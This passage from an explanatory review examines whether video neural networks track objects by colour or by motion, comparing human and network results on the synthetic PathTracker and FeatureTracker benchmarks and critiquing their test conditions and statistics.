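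The preference for appearance also depended on the task. When the researchers trained a network to tell three-point shots from free throws, maps of the image areas that most influenced its answers highlighted the moving arms and torso, even when the players' full appearance was visible. A jersey identifies a player but not the type of shot, so it did not help predict the answer in this task. Lei and colleagues treat such maps as supporting evidence, not proof, of what a network uses.

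In *SemanticMoments*, Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) blame the training data for a similar bias in networks that judge how alike two videos are. In popular collections, a single frame showing a cello is enough to label the action as playing the cello. The researchers built 250 sets of three videos: an original, one with the same motion but a changed appearance or viewpoint, and one with a similar appearance but different motion. Existing methods often failed to pick out the video with the same motion. Results improved without retraining when the researchers measured how a network's features varied over time, in addition to averaging them. The features therefore already contained some information about motion that was lost in averaging.

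### Is a predictive cue a mistake?

If colour gives the right answer in every training video, a network that learns colour has done exactly what its training rewarded. Calling colour a shortcut implies that the network should have learned something else. Some of the researchers behind the stars and moons accept this point, writing in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that position and shape were both valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. Their original paper says that which rule is the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

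Hermann and colleagues define bias without reference to anyone's intentions, by comparing a network with the best possible classifier for the same data. When cues are imperfect and correlated, even that classifier makes some use of the easier one, so they count only a network's excess reliance on it as a bias. They found such a bias in a ResNet-18 trained to classify birds photographed against land or water. The more reliable the background was in training, the more the network relied on it, and this effect was much larger than it would have been for the best classifier. When the bird and the background indicated different answers, removing the background's colour made the network more accurate.

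This standard can't show which cue is better for the two crossing dots, because a classifier that uses colour, motion or both makes no errors. Shah and colleagues suggest a different reason to prefer a network that uses several cues: it takes a larger disturbance to change its answer. Relying on colour alone is therefore a weakness, even though it causes no errors on the data the network was given.

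Motion can also be the shortcut. Suppose a company wants to follow a red van from one street camera to the next, and in all its training videos the van drives straight on at a steady speed. A network could learn to predict the van's path and ignore its colour. It would then lose the van at the first gap between cameras.

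## How are test videos built to separate the two strategies?

To separate tracking by colour from tracking by motion, researchers generate videos with a program that sets each object's colour, shape and position in every frame. This is hard to do with recorded video. In a clip of a basketball free throw, for example, it is hard to change the player's jersey, face, build or way of moving without disturbing the other three. In PathTracker, all the objects look the same, so colour can't help a model track one. In FeatureTracker, the objects in the training videos differ in colour and shape, and the test videos change the colours, shapes or paths.

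### PathTracker

Each PathTracker video shows a target dot and identical distractors in a frame of 32 by 32 pixels. As in FeatureTracker, the viewer answers yes or no to whether the target travels from a red square to a blue one. Malik, Linsley and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Challenge of Appearance-Free Object Tracking with Feedforward Neural Networks* that the blue square marks where the target finishes in a yes video and where a randomly chosen distractor finishes in a no video. Every video therefore ends with a dot in the blue square, so the last frame alone doesn't reveal the answer.

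The dots wander along smooth curves. From one frame to the next, a dot moves at most 2 pixels and turns by less than 20 degrees. All the dots in a video have the same speed, so speed doesn't distinguish the target.

When dots move in steps of up to 2 pixels, Liu and Lee's condition guarantees that the nearest dot is the right match only while the dots are more than 4 pixels apart. If 14 distractors were scattered at random over the frame, at least one would be within 4 pixels of the target a little under half the time. Some distractors also cross the target's path, where the limit on turning helps tell the dots apart.

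Linsley and colleagues make the task harder by adding distractors and frames, both of which produce more crossings. Their main tests use 1, 14 or 25 distractors and last 32 or 64 frames. In their example videos, the target crosses one distractor when there is only one, two when there are 14, and three when there are 14 and the video lasts 64 frames instead of 32. Longer videos also require the viewer to remember the target for longer. Malik and colleagues lengthen the paths without adding frames by speeding up the dots. At the highest speed, the dots travel as far in 32 frames as they ordinarily do in 128.

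Dots this simple could make the task too easy for a network with enough training videos. Linsley and colleagues therefore trained a standard 3D convolutional network on sets of different sizes and chose 20,000 videos, the point where adding more began to help less. People saw the videos enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels at ten frames per second. The first frame stayed on screen for an extra second to give them time to find the target.

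The objects in PathTracker look alike, so a network that tracks the target through their crossings must do so without colour. Its score therefore doesn't show what it would have learned from objects that looked different. Testing that requires training videos in which both colour and motion are available.

### FeatureTracker

FeatureTracker keeps PathTracker's squares, question and smooth paths, and adds colours and shapes that change. Each video has 32 frames of 32 by 32 pixels and shows a target and ten distractors. Separate rules control position, colour and shape, so researchers can change one without changing the others.

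To set each object's position, the program draws a random direction at each frame. If that direction is within a range that keeps the path smooth, the object moves that way. Otherwise it stays where it is for that frame.

The program varies only the hue of each object's colour. Hue is a colour's position on a wheel that runs from red (0 degrees) through green (120) and blue (240) back to red. Each object starts with a random hue, then all the hues move around the wheel in the same direction at a constant speed. The training videos use only half of the wheel.

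Shapes change according to rules from the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's model of patterns that evolve on a grid. Each object is a 5 by 5 grid of pixels that can be on or off. Under the first rule, an off pixel turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Under the second, an on pixel turns off if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours are on. The training videos use only the first rule, so objects grow, while the test videos with unfamiliar shapes use only the second, so objects shrink. (The appendix by Muzellec and colleagues pairs the rules with the opposite sets, which would not produce the growth and shrinkage it describes.) If every pixel in an object is off, an extra rule turns on the centre pixel so that the object doesn't disappear.

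The target crosses the paths of distractors, but in the training videos the distractors never cover it, so its colour stays visible at crossings, where motion is most ambiguous. Networks train on 100,000 of these videos, and people practise on 20.

An experiment with two overlapping striped discs inspired part of this design. In *Tracking in space and features with phase synchrony*, Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues (2024) expected regular changes in appearance to make tracking easier for any viewer who could use them. The discs often passed each other in colour, but the hues in this design all change together at the same speed, so they stay the same distance apart.

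### Why matching hues works in the training videos

To see how much a network could gain from this, suppose, with invented numbers, that the training hues run from 0 to 180 degrees and move by 2 degrees per frame. The target starts at 20 degrees, and two of the distractors start at 60 and 100. In the next frame the three hues are 22, 62 and 102. A program that stores the hue 20 and looks for the nearest one finds the target, at 22. Repeating this in every frame, it follows the target to 82 degrees in the last frame, when the two distractors are at 122 and 162.

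This program goes wrong only if a distractor's hue is less than 4 degrees behind the target's. A distractor at 17 degrees, for example, would move to 19, which is closer to 20 than the target's new hue of 22. A program that had learned how fast the hues change would look for 22 and avoid this mistake.

The program could also skip the frames between the first and the last. Every hue moves by 62 degrees over the whole video, so the program can add 62 to the target's starting hue and compare the result with the hue of the object that ends in the blue square. Suppose it can't distinguish hues less than 5 degrees apart, and starting hues are random between 0 and 118 degrees, which keeps the final ones within 180. It then gets every yes video right, and gets a no video wrong only if the distractor in the blue square is less than 5 degrees from the target in hue, which happens in about 8 per cent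 of no videos. With equal numbers of yes and no videos, it scores about 96 per cent without tracking the target.

If the speed differed from video to video, the program could use the order of the hues instead, because a target that starts with the lowest hue of the eleven objects also ends with the lowest. Tracking by motion works in these videos too, so separating the two strategies requires different test videos.

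### Changing one cue at a time

Muzellec and colleagues built nine test conditions to compare with videos like those used in training. Some remove the differences between objects, some replace familiar colours or shapes with new ones, and some make changes over time less regular.

| Condition | Colour | Shape | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Half of the hues, constant speed | Growing | Smooth |
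| Fixed colours | All green | Growing | Smooth |
| Fixed shapes | As in training | All 3 by 3 squares | Smooth |
| Fixed colours and shapes | All green | All 3 by 3 squares | Smooth |
| Unfamiliar colours | Other half of the hues, constant speed | Growing | Smooth |
| Unfamiliar shapes | As in training | Shrinking | Smooth |
| Unfamiliar colours and shapes | Other half of the hues, constant speed | Shrinking | Smooth |
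| Irregular colours | Familiar hues, random speed | Growing | Smooth |
| Irregular positions | As in training | Growing | Wider range of turns |
| Irregular colours and positions | Familiar hues, random speed | Growing | Wider range of turns |

One test removes colour as a cue by making every object the same green throughout the video, while keeping the objects' paths as smooth as before. Their shapes still differ, so a separate condition uses identical green squares to leave motion as the only cue, as in PathTracker. Green is within the range of colours in the training videos, so networks should have no trouble detecting the objects.

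A network that tracks objects of the same colour well may still rely on colour rather than motion when colours differ, as Program C does. A fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily show that a network relies on colour either, because two green objects that touch merge into a single green patch, which makes crossings harder even for a viewer who tracks by motion.

Some test videos replace the familiar hues with ones from the half of the colour wheel that the training videos leave out. The hues still shift together at a constant speed, so a program that matches each hue to the nearest one in the next frame would do as well as before. A program that tracks by motion would too, provided it could detect the objects.

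A network might fail to detect objects whose hues were absent from training. It receives each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue. If the training hues run from 0 to 180 degrees, every object has red or green at full strength, and the network can learn to detect objects from those two colours alone. It would then miss a pure blue object, at 240 degrees, which contains neither, even if it could follow motion well.

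Muzellec and colleagues similarly suggest that their own network has difficulty with unfamiliar colours because its first layer may not have learned to represent the missing hues. In their shorter paper, they had treated failure with unfamiliar colours or shapes as evidence that the viewer had not learned the right tracking strategy. That conclusion is too strong if a network can fail before it starts to track. The comparison with people is also uneven, because people had seen the whole colour wheel long before the experiment, while only some of the networks had, through earlier training on real video.

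In the irregular-colour videos, objects have hues familiar from training, but the hues change at a random speed. The objects should be as easy to detect as in training, and their paths are just as smooth. But a program can no longer find the target at the end by adding a fixed number of degrees to its starting hue.

Muzellec and colleagues do not specify whether all the objects in a video change hue at the same random speed or each at its own. In the invented example, the target and two distractors started at hues of 20, 60 and 100 degrees. With a shared speed, they might end at 65, 105 and 145, so a program that uses the order of the hues would still find the target. With separate speeds, they might end at 115, 90 and 130, and the target would have overtaken a distractor. Muzellec and colleagues describe colour as unreliable for tracking in this condition, which fits separate speeds better.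 Even then, a program that matches hues from one frame to the next could often follow the target until its hue came close to another object's.

In the irregular-position videos, the program allows a wider range of directions at each step, while colours and shapes change as they did in training. An object still moves only a short way between frames, so these videos test whether a viewer uses the smoothness of the path, not whether the viewer uses position.

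Widening the range of permitted directions may also make the objects move more. An object stays still whenever the program draws a direction outside that range, so a wider range should mean fewer pauses. If accuracy falls, part of the drop could come from this extra movement instead of the sharper turns.

None of FeatureTracker's nine conditions deliberately gives the target's colour to a distractor, as the swapped dots did. The conditions can show that a network needs colour to be present, familiar or regular, but they don't directly test which object the network would choose if colour and motion indicated different objects.

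### Backgrounds, textures and hidden objects

The standard videos have a plain background and objects that are always visible. Muzellec and colleagues also made versions that relax these limits. One has a moving background of smooth random noise. The noise changes at its own rate and never has the same colours as the objects, so a network still has a reliable way to tell the objects from the background.

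Another version makes the videos more realistic by giving each object a checkerboard, stripes, dots, noise or no texture. Only the noise changes over time, so most objects gain a feature that stays the same throughout the video, which makes re-recognition easier. If the program assigns these five options at random, a viewer could compare only the target's texture with that of the object in the blue square. This would give the right answer in all the yes videos and four fifths of the no videos, or 90 per cent overall if there are equal numbers of each.

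In one version, distractors can fully cover the target when their paths cross. This briefly hides the target's colour and position, so a viewer has to remember at least one or predict where the target will reappear.

Two more versions let distractors disappear. In one, Muzellec and colleagues remove the rule that lights the centre pixel of an object when it would otherwise have no lit pixels, so a shrinking distractor can vanish. In the other, distractors can leave the frame and come back, or enter it partway through the video. The target never disappears in either version, which keeps the question answerable but also lets a viewer rule out any object that disappears.

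### Control and realism

Linsley and colleagues argue that synthetic videos test networks more fairly because designers can control which visual features happen to correlate with the right answer. PathTracker's dots, for example, are identical, so a network can't use their appearance to find the answer, as it could use jerseys in the basketball clips.

Generated videos can still contain unintended clues. In a PathTracker video, one square marks where the target starts, and the other marks where the target finishes in a yes video or where another dot finishes in a no video. If dots tend to finish near where they started, squares that are close together make a yes more likely, and a network could learn this without tracking anything. The clue must be weak in long videos, because the 3D convolutional network that Malik and colleagues trained on 128-frame videos scored at most 58 per cent, where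 guessing would score 50. Training a network on the squares alone would show how much the clue helps in shorter videos.

Simple videos may also make networks look more capable than they are. Networks were more accurate than people in some conditions, and Muzellec and colleagues suggest that the videos were easy to learn because their statistics were simple. People can readily apply their tracking strategies to natural scenes, but Muzellec and colleagues had not tested whether their own network could.

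The colours are especially artificial. Real objects more often change colour separately, as when one car enters the shade before the others, than together, as when the sun sets over a street. When they change separately, the differences between their colours don't persist as they do in FeatureTracker's training videos. Colour would therefore be less useful for tracking to a network trained on videos of such traffic than to one trained on FeatureTracker.

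## How well do people and networks do when colours are unfamiliar or absent?

People track FeatureTracker's objects about as well in unfamiliar colours as in familiar ones, but most of the networks Muzellec and colleagues tested score little better than chance on the unfamiliar ones. The networks may have failed to detect the objects in those colours, so this result doesn't prove that they had been tracking by colour. PathTracker avoids this problem because its dots look the same in training and testing.

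### Identical dots

Linsley and colleagues recruited 180 people online. Each person practised on eight PathTracker videos with 14 distractors, then judged 72 more with 1, 14 or 25 distractors. One group saw 32-frame videos and the other saw 64-frame videos. Both groups did better than chance in every condition. Extra distractors lowered scores in the longer videos but not in the shorter ones. Average accuracy did not differ reliably between the two lengths.

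The researchers excluded 74 of the 180 people from these results for scoring below about 40 per cent in the practice trials, which means three or fewer right answers out of eight. Someone who guesses every time has a 36 per cent chance of doing that badly. If all 180 people had guessed, the rule would have removed only about 65, so guessing alone is an unlikely explanation for the exclusions. Some people may have mixed up the two answer keys. The remaining scores come from people who had mostly understood the task.

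The networks trained on 20,000 videos with 14 distractors, and the videos were either all 32 frames long or all 64. In the test with 32 frames and 14 distractors, nearly all the 3D convolutional networks reached the human range (the 95 per cent confidence interval around people's average), as did a video transformer that had first learned to classify photographs. These networks all did worse when the number of distractors changed, and none reached the human range with 25. Scores fell sharply on the 64-frame videos, even though the networks had trained on videos of that length. Only InT, a recurrent network that Linsley and colleagues designed for such tasks, matched people in every version of the test.

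The networks did worse with one distractor than with 14. This is odd because a single distractor seldom crosses the target's path, so a network that followed the target by its motion should have done better on these videos. SORT, a hand-written tracker that predicts each object's next position from its recent movement, did do better on them. When Linsley and colleagues gave it the exact positions of the dots, it beat every network on videos with one distractor but fell well below people on videos with 14 or 25. The networks must have learned something that depended on the usual number of dots. An unfamiliar kind of video can therefore lower a network's score even when the tracking is easier and colour plays no part.

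### Longer paths

Malik and colleagues used one standard 3D convolutional network, I3D, and made 20,000 training videos for each version of the task, so an unfamiliar number of dots can't explain their results. The table gives I3D's accuracy in per cent, with columns grouped by how far the dots travel.

| Distractors | 32 frames | 64 frames | 32 frames, double speed | 128 frames | 64 frames, double speed | 32 frames, quadruple speed |
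|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| 6 | 86.9 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 56.4 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| 15 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 63.0 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 55.4 |
| 26 | 81.0 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 51.6 | 51.1 |

The dots travel twice the basic distance in the second and third columns of scores, and four times the basic distance in the last three. Accuracy depends much more on this distance than on the number of frames. With one distractor, doubling the distance lowers accuracy by about 12 points, whether by adding frames or by making the dots faster. Linsley and colleagues suggested that longer videos are harder partly because a network has to hold the target in memory for longer, but memory seems to have been a small part of I3D's difficulty. The two drops may match by coincidence, though, since faster dots also move farther between frames, which makes them harder to link from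 one frame to the next.

The distance between the two squares may also have given I3D a clue on short paths. But this clue is equally useful with any number of distractors, so it can't explain why accuracy on the shortest paths falls from 93.9 to 81.0 per cent as distractors are added.

Malik and colleagues tried networks with a quarter or four times as many features. Neither did much better, and the wider one fell to chance on 64-frame videos with 26 distractors. They also gave I3D optic flow, a map of how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. It then scored between 78.5 and 93.4 per cent on the 32-frame videos, slightly less than without optic flow. I3D therefore had more trouble joining many movements into one path, as motion integration requires, than detecting movement between neighbouring frames.

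Some later and much larger networks do not share the weakness that PathTracker exposed in 2021. *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* (2025) examines networks that learned to generate video by removing noise from it step by step. The researchers used the internal activity of such a network to track objects. Motion features were enough to track visually identical balls in computer-made scenes, but a combination of motion and appearance worked better in real video.

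### Familiar and unfamiliar colours

For FeatureTracker, Muzellec and colleagues trained eight networks on up to 100,000 videos and tested them on 10,000 more in each condition. The networks were four 3D convolutional networks, two video transformers, InT, and the CV-RNN, a recurrent network that the researchers developed from InT. They also tested 50 people in two separate groups. The table gives people's scores and summarises how the networks compared.

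| Group and test videos | People's right answers | Per cent | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group: familiar colours and shapes | 417 of 511 | 82 | All but the transformers match or beat people |
| First group: unfamiliar colours | 426 of 510 | 84 | Close to chance, except the CV-RNN |
| First group: unfamiliar shapes | 420 of 518 | 81 | Much as on familiar videos |
| First group: unfamiliar colours and shapes | 441 of 515 | 86 | Close to chance, except the CV-RNN |
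| Second group: familiar colours and shapes | 368 of 400 | 92 | Two convolutional networks, InT and the CV-RNN match people |
| Second group: all objects green | 358 of 401 | 89 | Only the CV-RNN matches people |
| Second group: all objects square | 343 of 401 | 86 | Only the CV-RNN matches people |
| Second group: all objects green and square | 317 of 401 | 79 | Only the CV-RNN matches people |

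Unfamiliar colours did not lower people's overall accuracy, but they changed the kind of mistake people made. In videos with familiar colours, people were about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes or no. With unfamiliar colours, they were right in 95 per cent of the videos where the answer was yes, but only 73 per cent of those where it was no.

The second group scored 10 points higher than the first on familiar videos, a larger difference than any between conditions within the first group. Everyone in a group watched the same clips, about 30 per condition in the first group and 20 in the second, so a few easy clips could have raised the second group's score. The people in the second group may also have been better at the task.

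Whichever explanation is right, the gap makes "human level" an unreliable standard. Muzellec and colleagues found that six of the eight networks reached it on familiar videos when compared with the first group, but only four did when compared with the second. The change in a network's own performance between conditions is better evidence of what it relies on.

Changing the colours hurt the networks' performance far more than changing the shapes did. Replacing growing objects with shrinking ones hardly affected the networks, which shows that they could handle some unfamiliar conditions. Replacing the hues took most of them from human level to near chance. The CV-RNN did significantly better than the other networks with unfamiliar colours but still fell short of people.

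However, the convolutional networks and transformers became clearly less accurate when Muzellec and colleagues let distractors vanish or leave the frame, even though the target kept its usual colours and path. The accuracy of InT and the CV-RNN changed much less. Training on videos in which distractors appeared and disappeared made the networks more accurate on those videos and more robust on the others. Some of the fall in accuracy after a change of colour may therefore have nothing to do with tracking by colour.

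### Can the networks detect the new colours?

If the networks had learned a general rule of matching each hue to the nearest one in the next frame, they should have done as well with unfamiliar colours as with familiar ones. Their failure suggests they had learned something tied to particular hues. This could be a way of tracking the objects or just a way of detecting them.

Networks that classify still images have similar trouble with new hues. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) reports that shifting the hues of test images drastically reduces the accuracy of a ResNet-18. It proposes reusing each colour filter at several positions around the hue wheel, so that what a network learns about red things also applies to blue ones. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) applies a similar idea to coloured handwritten digits and finds that the modified networks handle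 new hues better than an ordinary one. These tasks involve no tracking, so a network can fail on unfamiliar colours for reasons other than tracking objects by colour.

Muzellec and colleagues suspected that the first layer was at fault. To test this, they first trained InT and the CV-RNN on videos with every hue and both rules for changing shape. They then kept each network's first layer fixed and retrained the rest on the usual half of the hues. Both networks did significantly better with unfamiliar colours, and the CV-RNN came closer to people, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

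Some of the original errors therefore occurred because the networks did not represent the new colours. The remaining errors could still come from poor detection instead of the way the networks track. The frozen first layer could respond to a blue object, but the later layers had trained without blue objects and might not have learned to use that response.

The researchers ran this control only on the two recurrent networks. Two of the convolutional networks had trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of human action clips, before training on FeatureTracker. Those clips presumably covered the whole range of hues, yet these two networks were also close to chance with unfamiliar colours. This is evidence that the failure wasn't simply due to lack of experience, but it isn't decisive, because the later training on half of the hues could have altered the networks' early filters.

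A network that shares its filters across hues would make a better control, because it would treat familiar and unfamiliar colours alike from the first layer onward. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) extends this sharing to saturation and brightness, and one of its networks classified images perfectly in a test with shifted colours where ordinary networks made mistakes. If a network of this kind learned FeatureTracker and still failed with new hues, poor detection would be a much less likely explanation.

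### Removing colour differences

Making every object green, a familiar colour, avoids most of the detection problem. InT and two of the convolutional networks matched the second group of people on familiar videos but scored below them when all the objects were green. By the definition used here, this is evidence that these networks relied on colour differences, although their scores could also have dropped because green objects merge when they cross.

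Nearly all the 3D convolutional networks tested on PathTracker's 32-frame videos reached human level after training on 20,000 clips of identical dots. Similar networks trained on up to 100,000 FeatureTracker clips did worse than people at tracking identical green squares, even though they faced only ten distractors, compared with 14 in PathTracker. Networks of this type can evidently learn to follow identical objects over 32 frames, but training on objects that differed in colour and shape seems to have left the FeatureTracker networks worse at it, as one would expect if they had learned to use those differences.

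This comparison is indirect. PathTracker puts the dots and the two coloured squares in separate input channels, which makes them easy to tell apart. Its dots also look different from the green squares in FeatureTracker, and the human scores come from different people. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a network on identical squares and another on coloured squares, keep everything else the same, and test both on identical squares.

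People also did worse without differences in appearance. Their accuracy fell from 92 per cent on familiar videos to 79 per cent when all the objects were green squares. Colour seems to have helped them mainly when the objects all had the same shape. Removing only the colour differences lowered accuracy by 3 points, which could easily be chance, but when all the objects were squares, making them all green lowered it from 86 to 79 per cent.

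With about 20 clips in each condition, one clip that everyone gets wrong lowers the score by 5 points, so even the 13-point fall amounts to fewer than three such clips. But the fall agrees with the earlier experiments in which people tracked objects more accurately when each had its own colour. People may have used appearance to find a target they had lost, or they may have lost it more often because green objects merged.

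Muzellec and colleagues describe the result as people performing better when more aspects of appearance change. But when every object is green, colours neither change over time nor differ between objects. The differences between objects are the more likely source of the advantage, because they let a viewer tell objects apart. A version in which each object had a different, unchanging colour would separate the two effects.

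### Networks that failed on familiar videos

The video transformers provide little evidence about colour, because they did poorly even on familiar videos and so had little accuracy to lose when a cue disappeared. One of the two, MViT, could not learn the task at all from scratch, so its reported scores come from a version already trained on Kinetics-400. VideoMAE, a transformer that first learns from unlabelled video, performed much like the other transformers.

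Muzellec and colleagues suggest that transformers need more than 100,000 videos because their design builds in few assumptions about images. Earlier training may also matter. In PathTracker, a transformer called TimeSformer reached human level on the 32-frame videos with 14 distractors after it had learned from photographs, but not when Linsley and colleagues trained it from scratch. The only TimeSformer in the FeatureTracker experiments had no earlier training and was small, with about 190,000 adjustable values compared with 33 million in one of the convolutional networks. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the CV-RNN was slightly smaller.

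The researchers also tested SAM 2, a model from Meta that marks the pixels of a chosen object and follows it through a video. They gave its smallest version the target's position in the first frame and did not train it on FeatureTracker. They counted a result as correct if the area shared by the marked region and the target was more than 0.9 of the total area the two covered. They report an accuracy of 0.001875 per cent on 1,000 familiar items, which would be much less than one item. If the figure is a proportion, it comes to about two items.

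Such a strict criterion is a poor measure of tracking. Suppose the target fills its whole 5 by 5 pixel grid and the model marks a square of the right size, one pixel to the left. The two squares share 20 pixels and cover 30 between them, so the overlap is 0.67 and the model fails, even though it has found the right object. Many targets are smaller. If a target has nine lit pixels, missing one pixel gives an overlap of 8/9, or 0.89, which also fails. A fairer test would check whether the marked area was closer to the target than to any distractor.

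SAM 2 may well lose the target in these videos. *SAM 2* (2024) acknowledges that the model struggles when similar objects, such as identical juggling balls, are close together, and suggests that modelling motion more explicitly could reduce such errors.

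## Whose accuracy falls when only colour or only motion becomes irregular?

Most networks scored close to chance on FeatureTracker videos with unfamiliar colours, but they may have failed to detect the objects in those colours. Muzellec and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another experiment by using only hues familiar from training. Its videos have irregular colours, irregular paths or both.

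The researchers suspected that people track objects mainly by movement, and use appearance only when movement isn't enough to tell objects apart, for example when one object hides another. If so, irregular colours should barely affect people's accuracy, but irregular paths should lower it. A network that had learned to track by colour should show the opposite pattern.

### The score and the results

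For people and for each network, the researchers compared accuracy on the irregular videos with accuracy on smooth ones, meaning videos made in the same way as the training videos:

difference = accuracy on irregular videos − accuracy on smooth videos

A network that scores 90 per cent on smooth videos and 70 per cent on videos with irregular colours has a difference of −20 points. Muzellec and colleagues treat a negative difference as a sign of strong dependence on the feature they made irregular, and a difference near zero as a sign of little dependence. They plotted the differences without listing the values, so the table shows only whether accuracy rose or fell and roughly how the differences compare.

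| Observer | Irregular colours | Irregular paths |
|---|---|---|
| People | No difference | Less accurate |
| CV-RNN | Smaller fall than with irregular paths | Larger fall than with irregular colours |
| Most other networks | Marked fall | Some fall, in some networks smaller than with irregular colours |

Most networks became less accurate when the paths were irregular as well as when the colours were, so they did not ignore motion. Only some of them lost less accuracy with irregular paths than with irregular colours. The main difference from people was that the networks also needed the colours to change regularly.

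The CV-RNN came closest to the human pattern. Unlike the other networks, it was trained with the help of a map showing where the target was in every frame.

### How firm is the result for people?

Muzellec and colleagues do not state how many people watched the irregular videos or how many clips they saw. The appendix reports tests of whether people did better than chance in eight sets of results, but all eight come from the experiments with unfamiliar or fixed colours and shapes.

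The published counts don't show who watched the irregular videos. About 17 people must have judged the videos with unfamiliar colours and shapes (roughly 510 answers per condition, at 30 clips per person), and about 20 must have judged the videos with fixed colours and shapes (400 answers per condition, at 20 clips per person). The other 13 of the 50 recruits may have watched the irregular videos or dropped out. The group of 20 could also have watched them, because the paper describes a test of 120 videos per person and that group's four conditions account for only 80.

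Two groups of people scored 82 and 92 per cent on the same kind of smooth video. If one group's score on irregular videos is compared with the other group's score on smooth videos, this 10-point difference could hide a real drop in accuracy or make one appear where there was none.

A result of "no difference" is also compatible with a loss of several points, because the number of answers is limited. If people gave 400 answers in each condition and were right about 92 per cent of the time, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points in either direction. The real margin would be wider, because everyone in a group saw the same few clips.

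Other research makes the result for irregular colours plausible, though. When Papenmeier and colleagues swapped the colours of continuously rolling balls, people did not clearly track them worse.

### What a fall with irregular colours shows

The networks had trained on every hue in the irregular-colour videos, so an inability to process those hues can't alone explain a drop in accuracy. Such a drop is therefore better evidence of reliance on colour than the failure with unfamiliar colours.

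Irregular colour changes could still make objects harder for a 3D convolutional network to detect, because its filters cover several frames at once and so learn short sequences of hues as well as single hues. In training, an object's hue might go from 20 to 22 to 24 degrees. If it goes from 20 to 21 to 27 in the test, each hue is familiar but the sequence is not, and a filter tuned to steady change may respond less. The effect should be mild if the steps are small.

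A network may also do worse on irregular videos just because they are unlike its training videos. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) raises the same problem for a model that processes sign language. If the model does worse when the signer's face is missing, it may rely on the face, or it may do worse because it was never trained on such videos. To tell these apart, the researchers trained the model again without the face, which they call controlled rearing.

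The same control would suit FeatureTracker. Researchers could train a new copy of each network on videos with irregular colours and test it on other such videos. If the new copy did as well as the original had done on smooth videos, that would show that the irregular videos contain enough information for that kind of network, and that the original's accuracy fell because of what it had learned to use. If the new copy also did badly, that kind of network might be unable to track objects without regular colours, however it was trained.

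The networks whose accuracy fell markedly when colour became irregular had probably learned something narrower than tracking by colour in general. A program that matches each hue to the nearest one in the next frame could often cope with irregular colours.

The networks may have learned where each hue ends up, for example that an object starting at 20 degrees ends at 82. These pairs would be useless for hues a network had never seen, and wrong for hues that moved at random speeds.

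Researchers could test this explanation by keeping each object's usual starting and final hues and shuffling the hues in the frames between. A network that compares only the first and last hues would be as accurate as before, while one that follows hues from frame to frame would get worse.

### Why the two falls are hard to compare

Changes in hue and bends in a path have no common unit, so if a network's accuracy falls more with irregular colours than with irregular paths, that doesn't prove it relies more on colour.

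Muzellec and colleagues say only that they randomised the speed at which hues change, which could describe a severe disturbance or a mild one. For example, speeds might range from 0 to 5 degrees per frame. If each object keeps one randomly chosen speed, its hue can move by anything from 0 to 155 degrees over the 31 steps of a video. If a new speed is chosen at every step, fast and slow steps largely cancel out. The total is then between about 61 and 94 degrees in 95 per cent of cases, and a network that had learned the usual total would often still be nearly right.

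Burgert and colleagues measured how much their changes damaged still images. By their measure, smoothing meant to remove texture left 52 per cent of it, along with 80 per cent of the shape. Scrambling small patches left all of the texture but only 18 per cent of the shape. Scrambling therefore removed much more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture, which is one reason to be careful with their conclusion that networks rely mainly on local shape.

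Researchers could write two reference programs, one that tracks only by colour and one that tracks only by motion. They could then adjust the videos until irregular colours lower the colour program's accuracy as much as irregular paths lower the motion program's. This would make falls in a network's accuracy easier to compare, although the comparison would still depend on how well each program was written.

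They could also test several degrees of irregularity. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues for this in research on the inner workings of language models, where the usual method is to delete a component and see what changes. Deletion tests only one level of disturbance, so it can't distinguish a part that suddenly switches on from one that responds in proportion to the disturbance. Testing one set of irregular colours has the same limitation. If people's accuracy stayed level as the colours became steadily more erratic, this would be much stronger evidence that irregular colour doesn't affect them than a single difference of zero.

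#### Erratic paths are harder for everyone

Making paths irregular also removes some of the information needed to identify the target by motion. Suppose a target moving right meets a distractor moving up, and they overlap for one frame. In the next frame, one object is to the right of the meeting point and the other is above it. If objects turn by less than 20 degrees per frame, the target must be the one on the right. If they can turn by 90 degrees, the target may have turned upwards and the distractor to the right, so even a viewer who tracks perfectly by motion will sometimes choose the wrong object.

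People's lower accuracy with irregular paths therefore shows that they use motion. But any viewer who uses motion would lose some accuracy on these paths, so the loss isn't evidence of a weakness, and its size can't be compared directly with the effect of irregular colours.

Erratic paths also change where objects go. An object that takes 31 equal steps, turning by a random amount of up to 20 degrees at each, typically ends about 28 steps from where it started, but only about 11 steps away if the turns can reach 90 degrees. These figures ignore the edges of the frame and the pauses in FeatureTracker's paths. Objects that stay closer to their starting points may pass different objects, and may do so more or less often. The distance between the red and blue squares would also change, which could cause errors in a network that had learned to rely on it.

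Retraining the network on irregular paths would help here as well, by showing roughly how well that kind of network can do on them. Only the gap between the retrained and original networks' accuracy on those paths would then reflect the original's dependence on the smoother paths it was trained on.

#### A network near chance has nothing to lose

The two video transformers did poorly even on smooth videos, so their accuracy had little room to fall. On a chart that shows only changes in accuracy, a network near chance could look the same as people, whose accuracy did not change when colours became irregular.

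A network's accuracy before the images are altered also affects comparisons between networks that have learned the task. Burgert and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on the originals. This works reasonably well with their 16 categories because guessing is right only about 6 per cent of the time. In a yes-or-no task, the 50 per cent expected from guessing must be subtracted from both scores before dividing.

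Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 95 to 75 per cent and another's from 65 to 55, where chance is 50 per cent. The first network loses more percentage points, but the second loses a larger share of its accuracy above chance (10 of 15 points, or 67 per cent, compared with 20 of 45, or 44 per cent).

### When one cue can replace the other

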